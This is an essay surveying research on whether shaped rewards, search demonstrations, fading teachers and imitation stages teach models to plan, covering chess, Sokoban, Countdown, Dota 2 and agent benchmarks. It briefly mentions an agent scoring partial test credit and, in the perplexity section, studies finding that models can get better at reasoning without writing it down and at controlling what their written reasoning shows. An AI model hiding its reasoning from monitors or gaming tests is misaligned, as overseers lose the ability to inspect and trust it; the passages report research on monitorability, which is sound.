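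This worked and training on the first node of a star did not, although both give the model only the first step of a plan, probably because chess positions come in every degree of difficulty. Learning to find a mate in one move helps a model find a mate in two, and even a rough judgement of a position makes the right move more likely. The star task has no easier cases to build on, and a rough judgement does not make the right node more likely.

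Such labels can transfer a lot of skill. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion labels. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. The model plays by scoring each legal move and picking the best, and it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess.

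The "without search" in the title means that no program explores continuations while the transformer plays. It doesn't rule out internal search, because Ruoss and colleagues measured playing strength and didn't look for plans in the activations. Their result is at least as compatible with the transformer having learned a vast collection of good heuristics. It does show that a system that appears reactive can learn a great deal from a teacher that searches, so strong play in new positions doesn't prove that the pressure to plan had its expected effect.

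### Demonstrations that include the search

Other researchers put the search into the training text. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) ran a standard search algorithm on mazes and Sokoban levels and recorded each position it considered and the estimated costs. A transformer then learned to write out this record, followed by the solution. It needed far fewer examples and parameters to do well than models that learned to write only the solution.

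The researchers then had the trained model produce several search records for each puzzle and trained it on the shorter ones that still led to the best solution. The final model solved 93.7 per cent of new Sokoban levels, while writing out up to 26.8 per cent fewer search steps than the algorithm it had first learned from.

Teacher forcing causes no trouble with these search records. On a star graph, a model can skip the look-ahead because it sees part of the answer during training. A search record puts the look-ahead before the decision, so each line follows from the ones already written, and the correct preceding text is what the model will need in use.

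Demonstrations can teach a model to search even when the recorded search is poor. In *Stream of Search* (2024), Gandhi, Lee and colleagues trained a model on simple search programs' written attempts at Countdown problems, including wrong turns, backtracking and complete failures. It solved about 51 per cent of new problems, compared with about 26 per cent for a model trained only on the shortest correct solutions. Those solutions show only what to do when every earlier choice was right, so they contain no examples of recovering from a mistake.

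After further training on its own successes, the first model solved 36 per cent of the problems it had previously failed to solve, including some that none of the original search programs could solve. Imitating weak search programs therefore didn't limit the model to their level of performance.

### Examples that decide what reinforcement can build on

In a follow-up, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why the same reinforcement learning helps some language models far more than others. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Llama about 30.

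Before reinforcement learning, Qwen tended to check its results and to back up when an approach failed. Llama seldom did either. The researchers gave Llama a small set of worked examples that contained these behaviours and others, such as setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Examples that only made the text longer didn't have that effect.

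Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as examples with right ones, provided they contained the same behaviours. So Llama gained from learning a way to look for solutions rather than from learning the solutions themselves. We would expect this from the equation for trait selection, since training can't spread a behaviour that never appears. Demonstrations are an easy way to make it appear.

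All of this search takes place in the text Llama writes, and we can't tell from the experiment whether its internal computation also changed. The four behaviours are also broader than search, because a model can check an answer or set a subgoal without comparing courses of action. Backing up and trying something else does come close to comparing them.

### Planning learned from ordinary text

Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, is also imitation. The model learns to predict each next token in an enormous collection of text, most of which people wrote with some idea of what they would say later. In at least one case, a model trained this way learned to anticipate, even though the path-star results might suggest that teacher forcing would prevent it.

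In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers traced its activations and found that candidates for the last word, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green".

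The model plans internally, and the interventions show that it uses the plan. The plan covers only a single line, and the active candidates don't prove that the model compares whole lines before choosing. Because Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after pretraining, the experiment can't show which stage of training produced the ability. But training on ordinary text does reward such planning, because guessing the rhyme makes the words in the middle of a line easier to predict. The useful signal therefore doesn't depend on a single token the way it does in the star.

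If pretraining teaches this kind of foresight, better pretraining should produce more of it. The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right),$$

which is lower for a model that gives the actual next tokens higher probability. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the many methods for building AI systems mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

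Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that lower perplexity in the pretrained model improved the ability of OpenAI's models to reason without writing the reasoning down, as did some changes to the network's design. The LessWrong writer draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability. Some networks pass their activations through the same layers several times, which could allow more unwritten reasoning steps.

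These findings concern reasoning in general, so they are indirect evidence about planning. A better predictor may do well without writing out its reasoning because it looks further ahead internally, or because it has better habits and needs fewer steps. Xu and colleagues found that internal look-ahead can remain shallow on at least one task even as models improve greatly in other ways.

Still, the recent trend in pretraining may make limits found in older models a poor guide to newer ones. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures for its own models on a fixed set of the company's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the ability to reason without writing out steps keeps improving as perplexity falls, newer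 models will begin reinforcement learning with more of that ability for training to strengthen.

Written search could become less informative at the same time. Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows. A model that has learned from demonstrations to write out its alternatives may keep doing so after it has started choosing among them outside its written reasoning.

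## What happens when the guidance is phased out

If an aid only postpones the pressure to learn search, the pressure should return when developers withdraw the aid, as they often do. Some give partial credit early in training and later reward only complete success. Others have a teacher influence the learner, then reduce that influence as the learner improves. Developers usually train language models on demonstrations first, then with reinforcement learning on outcomes.

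A developer can fade partial credit or a teacher by having the learner maximise, at stage $k$ of training,

$$J_k = J_{\text{success}} + \lambda_k\,J_{\text{guidance}},$$

and lowering $\lambda_k$ to zero. With potential-based shaping, $\lambda_k$ makes no difference to which policies are optimal, so the developer could leave it alone. Most other guidance has no such guarantee. The coding agent that always passes seven tests out of ten, for example, does well while each test counts but earns nothing once only a full pass does. It then has to change to earn any reward, but better habits might be enough.

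### OpenAI Five kept its shaped reward

OpenAI Five was a system that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which the system makes about 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training.

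Winning earned 5 points. The heroes also earned points for gold, experience and destroying buildings, and lost points for dying. The researchers modelled these extra rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but its guarantee doesn't apply because, for example, a hero keeps the reward for gold even after losing the gold. The researchers designed the reward at the start of the project, made only minor changes afterwards, and don't report ever removing the shaping.

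The extra rewards shrank within each game, but this wasn't a way of phasing out guidance over the course of training. For every ten minutes of play, the researchers multiplied all rewards except the one for winning by 0.6, so destroying a tower after 45 minutes earned about a tenth as much as at the start. They did this because heroes grow stronger as a game goes on, and the end of the game would otherwise have dominated training.

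The researchers kept the extra rewards but lengthened the horizon during training, from 60 to 840 seconds. A win ten minutes away counts for about 0.005 per cent of its value with a 60-second horizon and about 49 per cent with an 840-second horizon, so distant victories came to matter much more. When the researchers resumed training a skilled agent with different horizons, longer ones made it win more often, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes).

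A small side experiment trained an agent on wins and losses alone. It learned much more slowly than with the shaped reward, but reached a skill rating of 155, where random play scores 0 and a program with hand-written rules scores 100. It played the opening less well, but learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game. This result is consistent with the view that sparse rewards need a curriculum, because the agent trained mostly against itself. Each of those games gave one copy of the agent a win, so even a beginner received a signal. The opponent also improved at the same pace as the agent, which is a kind of curriculum.

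OpenAI did withdraw a different aid. Hand-written scripts made some of the system's decisions, and during the project the researchers handed several of these decisions over to the network. When they handed over the decision of when to pay to bring a dead hero back into the game, they did it all at once. The network made the decision badly, and the rest of its strategy adapted to those mistakes. The researchers then introduced changes like this in a growing share of games, and slowed down if the system's skill fell. When guidance is removed suddenly, an agent can get worse at things it already did well.

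The researchers also wanted to know whether the heroes planned their attacks or just attacked when they saw an opportunity. They trained small networks to predict a hero's actions from the system's internal state, such as whether it would soon help destroy a particular tower. In one game against the champions, this prediction rose for two heroes as they attacked a tower and fell when opponents chased them away. The internal state therefore contained information about what the heroes would do, but this doesn't show that they planned, because a habit of attacking nearby towers would also make attacks predictable. The researchers didn't alter the state to see whether the heroes' behavior changed, a test others later ran on the Sokoban agents.

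### From partial credit to pass or fail

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a staged reward with three fixed ones. The agents worked on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary. The itinerary must follow commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and meet the traveller's requirements, such as a budget or a ban on flying.

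Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters first imitated 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model. They then made five passes through 1,000 new requests, with one of four rewards:

- The dense reward combined the share of rules met in each category with credit for meeting all of them.
- The semi-sparse reward gave credit for meeting every rule in a category and for complete success, but nothing for the shares.
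- The sparse reward counted only complete success.
- The staged reward was dense for two passes, semi-sparse for two and sparse for the last.

The table shows the percentage of new travel requests each model completed successfully, and its average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions that it answered using a Wikipedia search tool.

| Training | Travel: 1.5B | Travel: 3B | Travel: 7B | Questions: 1.5B | Questions: 3B | Questions: 7B |
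|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| Sparse | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

The staged reward did best on travel for the two smaller models and worst for the largest. Wu and colleagues infer that small models need guidance in stages, while a stronger model can use detailed feedback directly. The evidence is thin. With 1,000 test requests, chance produces differences of about two points between equally good models, so the staged reward's 1.1-point lead over the sparse one at 1.5 billion parameters could be chance. The 5.8-point gap between dense and staged rewards at 7 billion is harder to explain by the choice of requests, but it could still reflect variation between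 training runs.

The paper also calls outcome-only feedback insufficient for long tasks. This seems too strong, since the sparse reward came within 3.3 points of the best result at every model size. It probably worked so well because imitation came first and gave it successes to reinforce from the start. Before imitation, the models almost never succeeded. Afterwards, if every request were equally hard, about 44 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success for the smallest model, and about 83 per cent for the largest.

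The agent receives all four rewards at the end of the attempt. They differ in how finely they grade the itinerary, but none of them indicates whether a particular database query was helpful or wasteful.

This is also an imperfect test of withdrawing the guidance. Only the last of the five passes used the success reward alone. The researchers kept whichever version of each model did best on a separate set of requests, and that version may predate the last pass.

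The results on factual questions are a poor guide to whether a model has learned a general way to look ahead, because the questions test finding facts more than planning. The ranking of the rewards also changes with model size. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on the dense reward had the lowest average of the four and did worse than before reinforcement learning. This could suggest that dense rewards teach narrower skills, and Wu and colleagues attribute it to overfitting to the travel task. The staged reward did worst at 1.5 billion parameters and best at 3 billion.

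Partial credit from the staged reward did not make up for the lack of easy tasks in training. The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded on 25.9 per cent of test requests when it was trained with this reward on hard requests only, compared with 49.9 per cent after training on a mixture of difficulties.

### Rewards that arrive during the task

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ERA*, also changed the timing of the rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images as input and directs a simulated household robot through tasks that can take more than 20 steps. The model first learned from demonstrations and related exercises. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for finishing then brought its success rate to 46 per cent on kinds of task it had not trained on.

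Two additions raised this to 60 per cent. The agent earned a reward the first time it reached each subgoal, and a penalty whenever it tried something impossible, such as picking up an object with its hands full. Each addition alone helped only a little. On a benchmark of shorter robot-arm tasks, similar additions raised success by 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that dense rewards matter most on long tasks. This is plausible, but the robot-arm tasks also depend more on precise movement, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

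The extra rewards stayed on throughout, so the experiment shows that they helped but not what happens once they are removed. The model also wrote a reflection and a plan before each action, where it could have searched in writing. The reward comparison measured only success, so the 14-point gain could have come from better plans or from fewer illegal moves.

### A long plateau and a sudden jump

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of learning after guidance ends. It introduces DELTA, a set of programming puzzles built partly from a 2010 game called Manufactoria. The model writes a program in an unfamiliar language to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given pattern of colours.

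A language model with 4 billion parameters failed every test puzzle in this family, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers tried three ways of training it:

- **Pass or fail throughout.** The model earned a reward only if its program passed every test case. It learned nothing, because no attempt succeeded.
- **Partial credit throughout.** The reward was the share of test cases passed. It rose for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every case.
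- **Partial credit, then pass or fail.** After a warm-up on partial credit, the researchers switched to the stricter reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of programs passed. Then the rate shot up, and the model ended up solving nearly every puzzle.

Partial credit was therefore useful at the start but not as a permanent goal. It brought the model close enough to succeed occasionally, which gave the stricter reward successes to reinforce. This looks much like postponed pressure. But "dense" again means finely graded rather than early, since the model received its score only after writing the whole program.

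The schedule doesn't work on every problem. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose modestly and then stalled without a single full success, so a pass-or-fail stage had no successes to reinforce.

Training on easier puzzles first could replace partial credit, but, as with the star-shaped graphs, only if those puzzles exercised the right skill. The researchers trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Puzzles about matching more elaborate colour patterns prepared it for the target family, but puzzles that treated colours as binary numbers did not.

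A sudden jump can also happen without a change of reward. In a separate experiment, the same model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could already solve a few of the basic problems, so training used the pass-or-fail reward from the start. The success rate stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to about 70 per cent.

### What a late jump can tell us about search

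It is tempting to read such a curve as the moment when a model discovers a new way of thinking. But group-based training can produce a long plateau and a sudden rise without any new kind of computation. In the formula from *Beam Model Technical Report*, the weight of a behaviour grows in proportion to how often the behaviour appears. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that use a successful method. While $p$ is small, each unit of added weight raises it in proportion to its current size, so

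$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx c\,p^2,$$

where $c$ depends on the training set-up. The time needed to go from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is then

$$\frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{p_1}\right).$$

Going from 0.1 to 1 per cent takes a time of $900/c$, while going from 1 to 50 per cent takes only $98/c$. On an ordinary graph, the first period looks flat and the second looks like a breakthrough, although the same method is spreading throughout. The calculation is rough and ignores changes in the method itself, but it shows why the shape of the curve is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

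The successful method could be a search, in which the model writes out several possible programs, traces what each would do to a tape and keeps the one that works. It could equally be a routine. Every puzzle in the family requires a program that detects a colour pattern, so a model that has learned one way to build such a program can adapt it to each new pattern. The test puzzles came from the same family, so either method could score near 100 per cent.

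The bouncing-ball experiment hints that the model learned routines rather than search. After training on separate skills, such as handling a moving box or gravity, the model solved 60 to 70 per cent of some problems that combined two of them. It solved almost none that required a qualitatively different idea, such as recognising starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model was merging pieces of code rather than inventing new steps of reasoning. This is only weak evidence against search, because a system that searches can also fail on unfamiliar problems.

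A better test than success rates would compare the model's written reasoning before and after the jump. If search had caused the improvement, the later texts should contain more alternatives, more predictions of what each would do and more choices that depend on those predictions. Deleting or altering the written comparison of alternatives should also change the final program. Detecting search inside the network would take probes and interventions like those used on the Sokoban agents.

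### A teacher that switches itself off

*Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues, 2026) tested a teacher whose influence fades. The teacher was a large pretrained model that suggested movements based on an image of the scene and a written instruction. It succeeded on only about 40 per cent of tasks by itself. The learner was a smaller network that controlled a simulated robot arm at high speed.

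The researchers asked the teacher for advice at no more than a fifth of the steps, and the learner had to match only the direction of the suggested movement. If $x$ is the learner's movement and $y$ the teacher's, the penalty is essentially

$$1-\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The penalty is 0 when the learner's movement and the teacher's suggestion point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. A learner that moves one centimetre to the right when the teacher suggests three therefore receives no penalty. As the learner's reward improved, the training procedure queried the teacher less often and gave the penalty less weight. Once the improvement passed a threshold, the procedure stopped using the teacher permanently.

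After a fixed amount of practice for each task, the average success rate across nine tasks with sparse or crudely designed rewards was 78.1 per cent with the fading teacher and 34.2 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning. A version that copied both the direction and the size of the teacher's movements reached only 35.3 per cent, even though its teacher faded in the same way. So a temporary teacher can still hold back a learner if the learner has to match it too exactly.

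When the teacher switched off, the learner's total reward dipped for a while, but its success rate held steady or rose. There is also good evidence that a learner can outperform its teacher. On two real-robot tasks, the final controllers succeeded 70 per cent of the time at lifting a cube, against the teacher's 47, and 80 per cent at moving one to a new place, against the teacher's 40.

This result is much weaker evidence about planning. Controlling an arm many times a second favours fast, accurate reactions, and a reactive policy could explain all of the improvement. In separate tests with tasks ten times as long, ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded within the practice allowed, while a guided learner averaged 40.3 per cent. But the teacher stayed on throughout those tests, so they don't show what happens when guidance is withdrawn in the setting where look-ahead would be most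 useful.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without worked examples

Language model developers withdraw demonstrations more often than any other aid, since imitation usually ends before reinforcement learning begins. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with R1, which first trained on worked examples and then went through several further stages.

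The reward for mathematics and programming problems was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* in Science News. R1-Zero nonetheless developed a range of reasoning behaviours. It also mixed languages and wrote hard-to-read text, which was one reason for adding the examples to R1. R1-Zero scored 77.9 per cent on a mathematics benchmark and R1 scored 79.8 per cent, according to a press release from Nature Asia.

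So a sparse reward can strengthen written reasoning without a special stage of worked examples, but this doesn't show that it can create such reasoning from nothing. R1-Zero's pretraining data already included a great deal of human problem-solving, and many mathematics problems are easy enough that a pretrained model sometimes solves them. The small difference in scores between R1 and R1-Zero doesn't measure the value of the examples, because their later training also differed.

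Demonstrations can matter more on long agent tasks. In *ERA*, a model trained with reinforcement learning without prior imitation scored zero on every task. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, describes a search agent that needed imitation before its output was well-formed enough to grade. An agent that can't yet write a valid command can't find out whether its plan was good, so the demonstrations may be teaching it the format of the task rather than how to plan.

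### When imitation limits later learning

Too much imitation can make later reinforcement learning less effective. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained copies of a model to navigate between screens, giving each copy between one and five passes through the same demonstrations before reinforcement learning. The copy with a single pass began reinforcement learning with a lower reward, but it learned faster and levelled off at the highest reward.

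The likely explanation is that repeated imitation makes a model's behaviour less varied. The heavily trained model may score better when imitation ends, but it rarely produces the alternatives that reinforcement learning could have strengthened.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) supports this explanation. It tested a gentler form of imitation that left the model's choices more varied. During reinforcement learning, this model improved slowly at first and then steeply, and it finished ahead of one trained on the same kind of task with ordinary imitation.

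A test score at the end of imitation can therefore be misleading. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that high scores didn't reliably predict the gains from reinforcement learning. For instance, repeating a small set of examples many times could raise the early score. *ERA* found nearly the opposite, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 between success before and after reinforcement learning. The two results may be compatible. Repetition can raise the score without adding any new skill, but the models in *ERA* differed in what their demonstrations and exercises taught, so a higher early score could reflect a skill that remained useful.

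Imitation can also widen the range of approaches a model tries. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) summarises studies in which examples from stronger models increased the number of correct approaches available to reinforcement learning. Whether imitation helps therefore depends partly on where the examples came from, as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues. The same training method can copy a person's short answer or the results of an extensive search, which contain very different information.

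The wider evidence is mixed. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites some studies in which imitation impaired later reinforcement learning and others in which imitation followed by reinforcement learning worked best. In one case, researchers found that software bugs explained some of the reported advantages of rival methods, and the two-stage approach outperformed those methods after the bugs were fixed. The survey also cites work in which versions of a model from early in imitation were better starting points than later ones.

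For planning, the length of the imitation stage could therefore determine whether withdrawing demonstrations has any effect. If imitation has almost eliminated a model's habit of considering alternatives, an outcome reward can do little to strengthen it. Wu and colleagues kept their imitation stage small for a related reason, to leave the models room to explore. None of these studies measured whether that room led to more search, and a more varied model might find a better routine instead of searching more.

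### What published training recipes reward

Recent recipes don't all move from dense rewards to sparse ones. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes language models trained first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The developers chose such problems partly to avoid training a separate model to assign rewards, since its errors could overwhelm the useful signal. Automatic checks are harder to arrange for tasks without a definite answer, which include many long agent tasks.

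Developers have published several ways to give partial credit on long tasks. For example, *KLong* uses rubric scores, and *FALCA* rewards individual turns. Wu and colleagues describe two more. E-GRPO gives research agents a partial bonus when their reasoning includes key facts they needed to find. DeepTravel uses a language model to judge each action of an AI travel agent and combines those judgements with a reward for overall success.

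If the judge's rewards are combined with the final reward until training ends, the agent never has to learn from the final reward alone. It may still learn to look ahead, but we can't infer from its success whether phasing out the judge would have led it to search more.
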